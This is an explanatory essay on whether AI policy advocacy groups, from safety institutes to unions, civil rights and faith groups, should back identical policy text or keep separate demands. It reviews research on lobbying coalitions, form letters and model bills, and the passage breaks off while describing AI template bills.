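# Should AI safety advocates agree on identical policy text or keep separate demands?

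## Who is pressing for AI rules, and what would agreement between them look like?

Many kinds of organisation now lobby for laws on artificial intelligence. Some fear that people will lose control of very capable systems. Others object to software already in use, such as programs that screen tenants, set production quotas or keep lonely teenagers talking. They appeal to the same legislators and face the same opponents, mainly technology companies and investors who want few rules or a single lenient one. They therefore have to decide whether to endorse one text or let each group make its own demands.

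The choice has become pressing in the United States, where Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, many states have passed their own, and the industry has lobbied for preemption, meaning a federal law that displaces state laws on the same subject. The European Union adopted one AI Act for all its members in 2024. Advocates worked on all of these laws but did not always coordinate.

### The groups

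AI safety groups are organisations concerned mainly with catastrophic risk or loss of control from advanced AI. One of the best known is the Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded in 2014. On its *Artificial Intelligence* page, the institute lists bias and misinformation among the harms of current models and warns of worse harms to come from systems more generally intelligent than people. It wants a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it.

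Not every safety group wants that. In *A guide to the AI tribes*, Justen describes a long quarrel over Anthropic, an AI company that former OpenAI staff founded in 2021. Some safety advocates think the company is hypocritical for building what it warns about, while others see a cautious developer whose example rivals might follow. He also finds that safety advocates have widened their concerns since 2023 to include job loss, child safety and the concentration of power. Justen discloses that he works at a journalism centre that receives money from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of safety work.

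AI ethics and rights groups are concerned mainly with discrimination, surveillance, labour and other harms from AI already in use. In their *Civil Rights Letter to House Democratic AI Commission* (2026), the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (a coalition of more than 240 organisations) and 29 co-signers describe systems that advised landlords to turn away qualified Black and Latino renters. They ask for compulsory bias audits and a right for individuals to sue. They also want Congress to write disparate impact liability into law, so that a person can win a discrimination case by showing unequal effects, without proving intent.

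Unions fear for jobs, pay and privacy at work. The AFL-CIO, a federation of 63 American unions with nearly 15 million members, warns of brutal quotas set by algorithms. It wants strong state and local rules and opposes any liability shield for AI companies. Performers have a narrower demand for control over digital copies of themselves. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails*, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA won contract terms in 2023 that require studios to get actors' consent and pay them before using AI to replicate their image.

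Child-safety groups worry most about AI companions, chatbots that behave like a friend or partner. Axios' *Youth and family groups push chatbot restrictions* (2025) reports that Common Sense Media, Fairplay and several consumer and family organisations recommended limiting them to adults and enforcing the limit with age checks. Common Sense Media has also backed narrower measures. In its *Statement on California Assembly Passage of AB 2023* (2026), its founder James Steyer welcomed a bill that requires a crisis response when a child signals self-harm.

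Conservative and faith groups share the worry about children and add others about family, work and human dignity. Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026) describes the Alliance for a Better Future, whose members include the Heritage Foundation and the Institute for Family Studies. The alliance planned to spend at least eight figures in 2026 and objects to federal plans that would eliminate state protections. USCCB's *U.S. Bishops Tell Congressional Leadership that AI Must Serve All of Humanity* reports that the country's Catholic bishops wrote to Congress about subjects including family life, warfare and the environment. Perrigo's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* reports that two evangelical leaders warned the president about automated labour and machines "that nobody knows how to control".

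A safety group could have written that last phrase, and the overlap goes further. Humans First, a conservative organisation, wants potentially dangerous frontier models (the most capable of their time) to undergo compulsory testing and get government approval before release, according to its letter in the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models*. The Family Policy Alliance belongs to both the conservative alliance and the coalition on companion chatbots. The labels describe what an organisation mainly cares about but are a poor guide to what it will sign.

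### How far apart are safety and ethics?

The best-known split is between the AI safety and AI ethics camps. Critics on the ethics side argue that talk of extinction takes money and attention from people whom AI already harms. Critics on the engineering side complain that calls for justice are hard to turn into working systems. The two camps argued publicly in 2023 over a letter asking AI companies to pause. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure how divided they are.

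Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, published between 2020 and 2025. A keyword search, followed by screening with a language model, left 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. They classed papers that matched only safety keywords as pure safety, those that matched only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and the rest as mixed. They labeled each author based on that author's papers. They then built a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers, linking any two who had written together.

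In that network, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp, compared with about half if the pure safety and pure ethics authors had paired off at random. But some 51% of the regular authors in the network had done both safety and ethics work. Roytburg and Miller's separate figures for each camp, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics, combine to 83.1% after leaving out every collaboration with these mixed authors. The 83.1% therefore appears to reflect how rarely specialists on one side write with specialists on the other.

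The finding on bridges between the camps is weaker. In their abstract, Roytburg and Miller attribute more than 85% of bridging connections to 5% of papers, and they kept that sentence in the conference version (Roytburg and Miller, 2026). Their results table, however, covers authors rather than papers. The best-connected 5% of authors sit on 88.1% of the shortest co-authorship chains between safety and ethics. But when Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels without changing the network, the figure was still 86.4%. Nearly all of that concentration therefore comes from a few prolific people who connect the network however its members are labeled, rather than from the rift. Reachability is better evidence of separation. Within five co-authorship links, 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs could reach each other, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

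All of this measures research ties, not advocacy. The network consists of people who publish at technical conferences, and two organisations can lobby for the same bill without publishing a paper together. Some organisations plainly do work together, though what signing a joint letter commits them to is a separate question. The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) lists signers including the AFL-CIO, the Leadership Conference, a church media ministry and the Future of Life Institute, which added its name after the letter had gone to Congress.

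### Five degrees of agreement

Advocates can agree to different degrees. To see the differences, suppose a state legislator is drafting a bill that contains this sentence: "A developer must report any serious harm caused by its AI system to the state regulator within 72 hours."

Under *identical text*, several groups back the same bill, clause or statement, word for word. For example, a safety group, a civil rights group, a union and a parents' group all endorse the sentence above, and their lobbyists give legislators the same wording. If a committee chair then offers 15 days instead of 72 hours, a group can accept only by persuading the others or breaking the agreement.

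A *shared floor* is a short list of minimum demands that all signers support, though each may ask for more. Here the four groups agree to oppose any bill that lacks a duty to report serious harm within 72 hours. Beyond that, the safety group wants reports of near misses during testing, the civil rights group wants biased decisions to count as serious harm, and the parents want a copy of any report that concerns a child. A floor works only if the signers would actually oppose a bill that falls below it.

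*Common principles* are agreed aims without the wording of a law. The four groups declare that companies should be open about the harm their AI does, but they name no deadline or regulator and do not say which harms count. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) consists mostly of such principles. One is that when an AI system causes harm, it should be possible to find out why and who is responsible. In *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, the organisers' own account, Hardin (2026) counts 33 principles and describes several joint drafting workshops. The declaration's supporters range from Steve Bannon to the Progressive Democrats of America. A few principles are more specific, including criminal penalties for some executives, but even those would need definitions and thresholds before a court could apply them. One signer, the Project Liberty Institute, warned in a note to its endorsement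 that the provisions on liability and competition "will need elaboration" as they are turned into policy.

In *joint opposition*, groups agree to block a measure without agreeing on what should replace it. Suppose Congress takes up a bill that forbids states to require incident reports. The four groups fight it together, although one wants the 72-hour rule, another wants 24 hours, and the union would rather have a right to sue than any reporting duty. They can leave those differences unsettled while the bill is pending.

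With *separate demands*, each group presses its own proposals. Only the safety group asks for the 72-hour clause, while the civil rights group works on audits and the parents on age checks. The groups may tell one another which legislators are undecided or promise not to attack one another's bills, but none speaks for the others.

Real documents often mix these forms of agreement. The signers of the Economic Policy Institute letter oppose preemption outright, which is joint opposition, and ask for worker protections in general terms, which is closer to common principles. They also want federal law to be "a floor, not a ceiling". That phrase is about how federal law relates to state law, not about a shared floor, which is a pact among advocates on what they will accept.

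### Why breadth costs content

Coalition breadth is the range of interests in a coalition, not the number of its members. Breadth is attractive because a legislator who can ignore a safety group may find it harder to ignore one joined by a union and a bishop. It also has a drawback, which a simple calculation shows.

Suppose several groups consider ten possible provisions for an AI bill, and each group independently accepts any given provision with probability 0.7. A provision enters the joint text only if every group accepts it, so the expected number of shared provisions among *n* groups is 10 × 0.7ⁿ. On average, one group alone would accept seven, three groups would share about 3.4, and six would share about 1.2. With six groups, there is a roughly 29% chance that the joint text would contain no provisions.

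The weak assumption is independence, because groups' preferences align on some provisions and conflict on others. In every row of the table below, each group accepts seven out of ten provisions on average, and only the pattern of acceptance changes.

| Pattern of preferences | Two groups | Three groups | Six groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, 0.7 for every provision | 4.9 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| Five popular provisions (0.9) and five contested ones (0.5), otherwise independent | 5.3 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
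| Two independent blocs, each represented, with full agreement inside each | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| All groups accept the same seven | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Each group refuses three, with as little overlap as possible | 4 | 1 | 0 |

When groups' objections are positively correlated, fewer provisions are lost. If some provisions are popular with nearly everyone, six groups keep 2.7 of the ten, more than twice as many as under independence, and almost all of those come from the popular half. The row with two blocs shows why a coalition's breadth differs from its size. A third or fourth group from a bloc already in the coalition removes no provisions, because it refuses only what its allies have refused. Provisions are lost when a group with a new interest joins. Negative correlation leaves far fewer provisions. If each group objects to provisions that the others like, three groups keep only one provision,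 and a fourth group removes it.

Groups usually resolve such disagreements with vaguer wording. A group that objects to "within 72 hours" may accept "promptly". If looser language raises each group's chance of accepting a provision from 0.7 to 0.95, six groups deciding independently would all accept about 7.4 provisions out of ten, up from 1.2. This largely explains how a declaration of 33 principles can attract signers who would never agree on a bill. But each provision then requires less of a company, and the legislator still has to choose the number of hours.

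The model is too pessimistic because it leaves out bargaining. A union with no strong view on testing rules can back them in return for a safety group's support on layoffs, and an indifferent group is much easier to win over this way than one that objects. The model also treats all provisions as equally valuable, but one enforceable reporting duty may be worth more than five studies and a task force.

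The calculation also leaves out the value of breadth. Six groups asking for a single clause might get it into law where three groups asking for three clauses would get nothing. A specialist group working alone on a bill that few people notice might do better than either coalition. Legislators in Brussels, Sacramento and Washington have now passed or rejected enough AI bills to provide some evidence of what each degree of agreement achieves, and under what conditions.

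## Do broad coalitions win more often?

Political scientists still disagree about whether lobbying coalitions work. *Lobbying coalitions and their determinants*, by Pritoni, Bitonti and Montalbano, reviews 80 articles published between 1985 and 2023. Some concluded that groups in coalitions get more of what they want, and others that they get less.

One problem is that researchers define "coalition" differently. Of the 80 articles, 59 define it as groups that actively coordinate, 12 include everyone on the same side of an issue, and six require a formal organisation. Estimates of the share of American lobbying groups that work in coalitions range from 7% to 90%, depending on whether the researcher counts formal alliances on a single issue or a general habit of working with others. If a safety group and a union each wrote in favour of a bill without ever speaking to each other, only some of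 these studies would count them as a coalition.

### What breadth offers and what it costs

A legislator deciding whether to back a bill seldom knows how voters and organised interests will react to it. If a union, a church and a trade association all endorse the bill, she learns that people who usually disagree can live with it. The partners also bring different knowledge, since a union may know how managers use scheduling software while a safety group knows how a model behaves under testing. In *Strange Bedfellows*, a book about advocates for poor Americans before the welfare reform of 1996, Robin Phinney argues that such groups make up for a lack of resources by working with varied partners. The advocates chose these partners issue by issue. An alliance of unlike groups is also hard to build and keep, which gives lawmakers a reason to take it more seriously than a letter that required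 no effort to sign.

The alliance is credible because it is difficult, but that difficulty is also its main drawback. Members have to hold meetings, give up some demands and share the credit. They may upset their supporters by appearing beside an old opponent.

Groups that want the same law may also be tempted to leave the lobbying to others. *Influence activities, coalitions, and uniform policies* (Friedman and Heinle, 2019) presents a mathematical model of lobbying over financial regulation. When a single policy applies to every firm, each firm benefits from the others' lobbying whether or not it contributes. Likewise, every advocacy group that wants a law on AI developers benefits if it passes, whether or not the group lobbied for it. Suppose the law is worth 100 units to each of six groups, and a month of lobbying costs a group 8 units and raises the bill's chance of passing by five percentage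 points. The six groups together gain 30 units, but the group that lobbies gains only 5, which is less than the 8 it spends, so no group will lobby if each considers only its own interests.

In Friedman and Heinle's model, this free riding gives firms a reason to form a coalition, because members can agree to share the effort, though they still have to keep the agreement. Heaney and Leifeld suggest in *Contributions by Interest Groups to Lobbying Coalitions* that political variety may help, because members may put more into a coalition if they see support from both parties as a sign that it will win. Breadth could therefore raise or lower members' effort.

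Dodyk (2024), in *Information collusion in lobbying coalitions*, models two groups that can each pay to investigate whether a policy would work, and a policymaker who wants a good policy and has an alternative. In Dodyk's illustration, a proposal starts with a 25% chance of being good. One favourable finding raises the chance to 60%, and two raise it to about 87%. If the policymaker's alternative has a 70% chance of being good, neither group can persuade her with a single finding, but a coalition can persuade her by putting two favourable findings behind one proposal, which also leaves her better off.

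Now suppose the alternative has only a 45% chance of being good. The coalition obtains one favourable finding and one unfavourable one. A policymaker who saw both would put the proposal's chance at 33% and reject it, but the coalition shows her only the favourable one. She cannot tell whether the members hid a bad result or never looked for a second one, so she puts the chance at about 51% and accepts. If the groups had pressed rival proposals, competition would have pushed them to reveal more. Researchers usually assume that a coalition gives lawmakers better information than its members would give separately, but Dodyk points out that nobody has tested this.

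### Busy issues and quiet ones

If breadth has both benefits and costs, its net effect should depend on the circumstances. *When Diversity Works* (Junk, 2019) studied 122 active coalitions on 50 policy issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. It compared the range of social and economic interests in each coalition with the coalition's success in getting the policy it wanted. More varied coalitions did better than coalitions of similar groups on issues where many advocates had mobilised, but worse on quieter issues. Averaging over all 50 issues could have hidden both effects.

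Junk gives two reasons to expect this. Policymakers on a crowded issue worry about the political repercussions of a decision that lacks broad support, so they value evidence of agreement more. Coalition members also face more competition, which gives them a stronger incentive to settle their differences. On a quiet issue, policymakers have little to fear, but the coalition's members still have to meet to reach agreement.

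Junk measures salience by attention among lobbyists, which may differ from attention in the press. If her pattern carries over to AI, a safety group fighting over a widely covered frontier-model bill should benefit from varied allies, such as a union and a church. The same group might do better with one or two close allies when a regulator is designing an incident report form.

Evidence from American regulators complicates that second piece of advice. Maraam Dwidar, a political scientist, studied comments that organisations had co-signed on nearly 350 rules proposed by federal agencies between 2005 and 2015. According to the Maxwell School's *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (2021), agencies favoured recommendations from coalitions with varied kinds of organisation, but not from bipartisan coalitions or those dominated by business. Coalitions had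 more influence when they were larger and better funded, and when the rule attracted little attention. Junk's results would instead suggest that varied coalitions struggle on rules that attract little attention.

The difference may lie in the kind of official. Judge-Lord's *Policy Influence*, a study of pressure campaigns aimed at federal agencies, quotes the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau telling campaigners that it must base its rules on the facts and the law. Officials in that position may value a varied coalition for its members' expertise, which they can use whether or not the public is watching. Nelson and Yackee's (2012) survey of participants in federal rulemaking fits this reading. As Dodyk summarises it, coalitions had influence when they showed consensus behind a position and included members who could supply technical information. Nelson and Yackee also found that larger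 coalitions did better. Advocates therefore have reason to be cautious about applying Junk's advice on quiet issues to an agency, since all her cases come from Europe and cover many kinds of policy issues.

### Variety, size and old friends

Congressional committees were more likely to take up bills supported by many different industries and causes, according to Lorenz's study of more than 4,700 bills from five Congresses, beginning in 2005. Lorenz describes the results in LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*. Committee action matters because most bills die in committee. Large coalitions tended to do worse than small ones, other things equal, and campaign contributions made no measurable difference. Variety helped more when the two parties shared control of the government, because a bill then had to satisfy a wider range of people.

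Lorenz gives the 2017 tax cuts as an example. More organisations opposed the bill than supported it, but the opponents represented a narrower range of interests, and the bill became law. Republicans controlled Congress and the White House and had wanted tax cuts for years, so the example illustrates the argument but is weak evidence for it. The larger dataset is also limited because it came from MapLight, a nonprofit that recorded positions on only about a fifth of bills and concentrated on those that drew attention. Lorenz's finding that variety helps may therefore come from bills that drew attention, where Junk found the same.

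California provides a fuller record. Committee staff there list every organisation that sends a formal letter for or against a bill, and a political scientist has analysed those lists for 33,176 bills from 1997 to 2018. The study sorts organisations into 14 types and gives each group of supporters a diversity score:

diversity = 1 − (s₁² + s₂² + … + s₁₄²)

Each *s* is the share of supporters belonging to one type. A coalition of ten unions scores 0. A coalition of six business groups, two unions and two local governments scores 1 − (0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04), or 0.56. The score gets closer to 1 as supporters are spread evenly across more types.

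Bills with more supporters, or more varied ones, were more likely to pass, though the gains were modest. A one-point increase in the variety score, which is nearly its whole range, raised a bill's odds of passing by about 20% to 25%. That would take a bill with a 50% chance of passing to about 55%. Each supporter beyond the average raised the odds by 1% to 3%, so ten more would take the same bill to between 52% and 57%. When supporters were both very numerous and very varied, the combined gain was smaller than the two separate effects would suggest.

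The study focuses on organisations that represent racial minorities. They appeared in larger and more varied coalitions than other groups, and about 66% of the bills they supported passed, close to the rate for business. But variety clearly helped those bills only when the coalition was small, and it made almost no difference to other bills at any coalition size. These results support broad coalitions less strongly than the overall figures do.

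Whether the supporters had worked on the same side before seemed to matter more. Among the quarter of bills whose supporters had the longest record of taking the same side, the penalty for minority groups in large, varied coalitions mostly disappeared. Two policing bills from 2019 and 2020 show what such a record looks like. AB 392, which passed, had more than 200 supporting organisations of eight types, while SB 731, which failed, had 66 of six types. Asian Americans Advancing Justice, a civil rights organisation, backed both. It had previously sided 27 times with a union that supported AB 392 and 13 times with a union that supported SB 731. Two bills can differ in many other ways, so the pattern across thousands of bills is stronger evidence than this pair.

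Dwidar reached a compatible conclusion after following more than 20,000 organisations and 1,700 coalitions that worked for social, racial and economic justice. PHENND's *New Book*, a notice of the resulting book, reports that the only coalitions that succeed systematically are those whose members have varied backgrounds and specialties and whose structure helps them learn together and adapt. AI advocates are at a disadvantage here. The Alliance for a Better Future, the conservative group launched in 2026, has had little time to build a record with unions or civil rights organisations.

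Another reason for care in applying the California figures to AI is that a safety institute and a digital privacy group would probably both count as public interest groups. A coalition of the two could bridge a bitter division within AI advocacy and still score 0 for diversity. Legislators may also see no diversity in it, and could more easily recognise the diversity that a union or a church would add.

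### Do groups ally because they are weak?

Much of the older research found no benefit from coalitions. *United in fear*, by Hanegraaff and Pritoni, cites a series of null findings, including work by Heinz and colleagues (1993), Haider-Markel (2006) and Bunea (2013). A later review by Pritoni and colleagues lists the same three studies as evidence of a negative relationship. Because the two papers classify the same studies differently, counting studies on each side is a poor way to settle the question.

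Hanegraaff and Pritoni asked why groups keep forming coalitions if coalitions do not help. They argue that groups prefer to lobby alone and look for allies when they feel weak. A strong group has little reason to compromise or share credit because it expects to get some of what it wants anyway, while a weak group expects to lose and has less to give up. Coalitions then lose because they fill up with weak groups.

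To test the first part of this argument, they used a survey of around 3,000 interest groups in six European countries and at EU level, with a response rate of 38%. The groups reported how often in the past year they had helped to establish coalitions, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (once a week). Groups that thought themselves less influential than their potential allies had a predicted score of 2.6, compared with 2.3 for those that thought themselves more influential. Fear of running out of money had a similar effect, with groups that had no such fear scoring 2.05 and those with a great deal of it scoring about 2.33.

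These differences are consistent but small, and one result fits the theory poorly: groups with larger budgets formed coalitions more often than poorer ones. Hanegraaff and Pritoni reply that strength relative to competitors is what matters, and that rich groups tend to compete with other rich groups. The wider literature is also mixed. In the review by Pritoni and colleagues, 11 of 12 tests supported the idea that weaker groups are more likely to ally, but five of seven supported the idea that stronger groups are. The reviewers suggest that groups may need a minimum level of strength to join a coalition at all. The survey cannot confirm that coalitions lose because their members are weak, since it covers who forms coalitions, not who wins.

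Junk's *Co-operation as currency* surveyed advocates on 50 issues in the same five countries as her work on diversity. Those who cooperated more actively, by exchanging information, planning together or taking a joint position, reported more influence. The benefit was greatest for advocates with few economic resources, according to LSE's *Success through cooperation* (2019), a summary of the research. Spending more money on an issue had no reliable effect overall.

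Junk's measure of success is weak because it relies on perceived influence, and an organisation that has spent months in a coalition has a strong motive to believe the time was well spent. Only about a third of the 1,410 advocates who received the survey completed it, and the busiest or most disappointed may have been the least likely to answer.

Junk's results and those of Hanegraaff and Pritoni can both be right. Weak groups may ally more often and gain more from it, but still lose more often than strong groups that work alone.

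### How coalitions can help and still lose more often

A similar problem arises when groups form coalitions mainly on hard issues. Suppose there are 100 easy issues, on which a group working alone wins 60% of the time, and 100 hard ones, on which it wins 20%. Joining a coalition raises the win rate by ten percentage points on both kinds of issue. Groups form coalitions on only 20 of the easy issues, because they see little need for help there, and on 80 of the hard ones.

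| | Issues | Wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, coalition | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| Easy, alone | 80 | 48 | 60% |
| Hard, coalition | 80 | 24 | 30% |
| Hard, alone | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| All coalitions | 100 | 38 | 38% |
| All lone groups | 100 | 52 | 52% |

Coalitions win 38% of the time and lone groups 52%, even though every coalition improved its members' chances. This is selection bias, because the groups in coalitions had worse chances to begin with and the coalitions' help did not make up the difference.

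In this example, the choice of issues alone puts coalitions 24 points behind, so they would have to raise their members' chances of winning by 24 points for the overall win rates to be equal. Coalitions might therefore provide a large benefit even when a study finds no difference in win rates.

The bias can also exaggerate the benefit of coalitions. If groups formed coalitions on 80 of the easy issues and 20 of the hard ones, coalitions would win 62% of the time and lone groups 28%. That 34-point gap would be more than three times the actual ten-point benefit.

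In the review, six of seven tests supported the claim that groups ally more when an issue is conflictual or draws a lot of attention. Those fights are probably harder than average, which suggests that simple comparisons understate what coalitions achieve. But *Policy Influence* raises the possibility that comparisons overstate it for public pressure campaigns, because groups may decide whether to mobilise based on how likely they think they are to win.

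The obvious remedy is to compare issues of similar difficulty. Looking at the easy and hard issues separately in the table reveals the ten-point benefit, but real issues aren't labeled easy or hard. The California study accounted for the topic, the year, the bill's author and the number of groups on each side, but its author still declined to claim that coalitions caused bills to pass. Groups may have recruited more partners because a bill was in trouble.

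A proposal that many interests already like will attract a varied coalition and will probably pass whether or not anyone organises one, so the coalition's variety may be a sign of the proposal's popularity rather than a cause of its success. This is a serious objection to the findings from Congress and California. It is a weaker objection to Junk's, because popularity should also make varied coalitions look successful on issues that get little public attention, and she found the reverse. Her result could still have other explanations, such as varied coalitions taking on harder fights on those issues.

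The evidence is therefore a better guide to when breadth might help than to how much. The most defensible reading is that, on a contested bill, one recognisably different partner helps a group more than several similar ones, especially if the group and that partner have worked together before. None of this evidence supports adding partners just to make the list longer.

### Did the members back the same wording?

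Most of these researchers recorded who belonged to a coalition and whether it got what it wanted. Advocates choosing between one text and several also need to know whether the members asked for the same thing in the same words. *The Logic of Brokerage* (Hanegraaff, Pritoni and Crepaz, 2025) observes that scholars generally assume shared policy goals hold coalitions together. But groups that share a goal can agree to almost any degree, from backing identical text to merely coordinating separate demands. A researcher who counted active cooperation would record a coalition in both cases.

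Some of the data are more relevant to whether advocates should agree on identical text. Every organisation on a California support list had endorsed the same bill, and the organisations in Dwidar's study of agency rules had signed the same comment. In Hanegraaff and Pritoni's survey, 71% of groups said they collaborated with others on joint statements or position papers.

Testing whether the common wording helped, though, would require comparing these groups with others that wanted the same policy but asked for it separately. Dwidar's data on co-signed comments cannot provide that comparison. The California lists cannot either, because they do not show whether a bill's supporters would have done better by dividing their efforts among several bills. Nelson and Yackee's finding about consensus comes closest to answering the question, but groups can reach consensus without using identical text.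 A union and a safety group, for example, can both ask for a 72-hour reporting deadline in differently worded letters.

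## Does it help when everyone uses the same words?

How much identical wording helps depends on how it is used. Suppose the union and the safety group agree on one sentence about a 72-hour reporting deadline. If they ask supporters to send it to legislators, it may carry little weight, because officials tend to discount copied messages. If they offer it to several states as a bill, legislators with little staff will often welcome it. If they make it the sole demand of a public campaign, support will be easy to count, but loose wording would let politicians endorse it without committing to much.

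### Copied letters to Congress

Congressional offices have long had more mail than they can read carefully. According to *How Capitol Hill Is Coping With the Surge in Citizen Advocacy*, a report by the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that studies how Congress works, Congress received about 200 million messages in 2004. That was four times as many as in 1995, but members' personal offices had no more staff. The foundation surveyed more than 300 congressional staff in 2005. Only 3% said that identical form letters sent by post would have "a lot" of influence on an undecided member, compared with 44% for individually written letters. Half believed that identical messages were sent without the knowledge or consent of the constituents named on them, and another quarter were unsure.

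Staff may overstate how much a sincere letter influences their boss, so an experiment is more useful. In *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus*, Henderson, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues asked 101 senior congressional staff to imagine that their office had received letters about a bill. The researchers randomly varied the number of letters, how similar their wording was, the position they took and who wrote them. Staff then rated, from 1 to 4, how likely they would be to mention the letters to the member, how much the letters would count in their advice, and how well the letters represented constituents.

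| Average rating (1 to 4) | Likely to mention | Weight in advice | Representative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 letters | 2.08 | 2.12 | 1.92 |
| 20 letters | 3.00 | 2.67 | 2.38 |
| 200 letters | 3.44 | 2.81 | 2.59 |
| Different wording | 3.09 | 2.76 | 2.32 |
| Similar wording | 2.59 | 2.30 | 2.30 |

Similar wording lowered the first two ratings by about half a point and left the third almost unchanged. Staff considered copied letters about as representative as others but less worth passing on, perhaps because copying takes little effort. Going from 20 letters to 200 raised the likelihood of a mention by 0.44 points, slightly less than similar wording lowered it. If the two effects add up, 200 copied letters are about as likely to reach the member as 20 that people wrote themselves. The sample was too small to test that combination directly, and fewer than one in ten of the staff invited took part.

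Who wrote the letters seemed to matter too. Letters from members of a citizens' group got lower ratings on all three questions than those from employees of a large local company. This may put advocates at a disadvantage when their opponents are large employers.

Individually written letters may not achieve much either. LegBranch's *Staff perspectives on the state of constituent correspondence in the U.S. Congress* describes a survey of staff in 26 offices. Staff typically logged a message as for or against a bill, sent a thank-you letter, and saw little in it that could inform policy. They said that automated, low-effort advocacy tools had made digital messages less valuable. A group that sends an office many form emails may therefore make staff less likely to pay attention to messages from its allies' supporters.

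A joint letter from organisations should avoid the main suspicion about form emails, which is that the senders never knew what they had sent, because an aide who doubts that a union really supports the letter can telephone the union. In interviews with Henderson and colleagues, staff said they commonly tell members where interest groups stand on a bill, and that they seek out affected groups when nobody has written in.

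### Mass comments on federal rules

Before a federal agency issues a rule, it usually has to publish a draft and consider public comments. Advocacy groups often supply text for their supporters, who sometimes send in hundreds of thousands of copies.

Steven Balla and colleagues studied 1,049 mass comment campaigns on 22 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules. According to Judge-Lord's *Policy Influence*, the agency was more likely to cite organisations' detailed comments than form letters, and its changes to the rules matched the detailed comments more closely. A form letter gives an agency little detail it can use. The average campaign comment is 223 words long, according to George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center.

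Judge-Lord objects that this comparison treats two parts of one effort as rivals. The Sierra Club's lawyers may send the EPA a long technical comment while its digital team collects thousands of form letters to show that the public agrees. The agency will naturally cite the lawyers' comment. A fairer test is whether the lawyers do better when a mass campaign backs them.

Judge-Lord examined 31 rules that had drawn mass campaigns and 45 that had not. Each coalition received a score from −2 (the rule moved decidedly away from what it wanted) to 2 (it got most of what it asked for). Coalitions that ran campaigns did not consistently score higher, and in one model, public-interest coalitions with campaigns scored about a point lower than those without.

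That does not show that campaigns backfire. When Judge-Lord compared the same organisations across different rules, the poor results came mainly from campaigns that failed under the first Trump administration. Public-interest groups often campaign when they expect to lose, because a campaign also brings in supporters and donors for the next one.

Two cases illustrate the lack of a pattern. On a rule about which waters the Clean Water Act protects, the Natural Resources Defense Council sent 69 pages of technical argument, and its coalition generated more than 940,000 comments. The coalition scored 1 because it got some of what it wanted. On an air pollution rule, a coalition led by Earthjustice also scored 1, without a mass campaign.

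Mass comments might still work indirectly, by prompting members of Congress to write to the agency. Judge-Lord reports in the abstract that coalitions did better when they mobilised more legislators, but the estimate in the results is only about 0.01 of a point per legislator, too small to distinguish from zero.

Neither study isolates the effect of the wording. Judge-Lord detects campaigns by looking for ten-word phrases that at least 100 comments share, then compares coalitions that ran campaigns with those that did not. To learn whether duplication itself did harm, a researcher would have to compare copied comments with individually written ones from equally committed people. The Center for Progressive Reform argues that officials should not dismiss a comment because a group supplied its language, since companies also pay professionals to draft theirs. That complaint about a double standard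 is fair, but a company's comment usually arrives once, with evidence attached, while a second copy of a form letter adds only another name to the count.

### Why legislators copy bills

Many state legislators lack the time or staff to write the exact wording a new law needs. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative organisation with corporate funding, supplies model bills that its corporate and legislative members approve together, along with research, talking points and expert witnesses. Legislators pay $50 a year to belong, while companies pay thousands.

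*Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2014) combined leaked ALEC records with a survey of legislators, both from 1995. The median state enacted three ALEC bills that year. The paper's model predicts about 14 ALEC bills in a state whose legislators spend the least time on policy, relative to activities such as campaigning, and about two in a state whose legislators spend the most.

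In records for 1,236 legislators in ten states, those with no committee leadership post, who usually have less staff help, took an estimated 17% of their bills from ALEC, compared with 7% for those with three or more posts. Among the most conservative legislators, the estimates were 35% and 10%. Among the most liberal, leadership posts made no detectable difference. A template therefore seems to save work mainly for legislators who already agree with it.

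These are correlations from 30 years ago, but legislators have described the same motive. Gene Whisnant, an Oregon state representative, called ALEC "a great resource" for someone whose staff was his wife, working half-time, and a part-time aide. Tommy Thompson, who later became governor of Wisconsin, recalled taking ALEC's ideas home to "disguise them a little bit, and declare that 'It's mine.'"

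Copying is common well beyond ALEC. Journalists at USA TODAY, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity found at least 10,000 bills over eight years that legislators had copied almost entirely from templates. More than 2,100 of them, slightly over a fifth, became law. Nobody compared that rate with the rate for similar bills that legislators wrote from scratch, so it isn't evidence that copying helps a bill pass.

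A template can also pass almost everywhere and change little. "Right to Try" laws, which let terminally ill patients seek drugs that regulators have not fully approved, passed in 41 states and then in Congress in 2018. But patients had been able to get experimental drugs since the 1970s, and about 1,000 a year were already doing so through a federal programme. Advocates who measure success by the number of states that adopt their AI bill could likewise overestimate its effect.

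Even a good template does not spread by itself. Hertel-Fernandez told the journalists that ALEC gets to know legislators when they are first elected and meets them again at events every year. He thought progressive groups had failed to match ALEC because they had not invested in such relationships. A new coalition of AI groups could write an excellent model bill and still have nobody in most state capitols to introduce it.

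### How far have AI templates spread?

In *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2025) searched 1,804 bills on AI and automated decisions for copied text. Members of Congress and state legislators introduced the bills between January 2023 and mid-April 2025. Researchers at Brown University worked on the project with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which also lobbies on AI.

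They compared the bills with three templates. Workday, which sells human resources software, promoted one. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law wrote another, the Online Civil Rights Act. The third was ALEC's Model State Artificial Intelligence Act.

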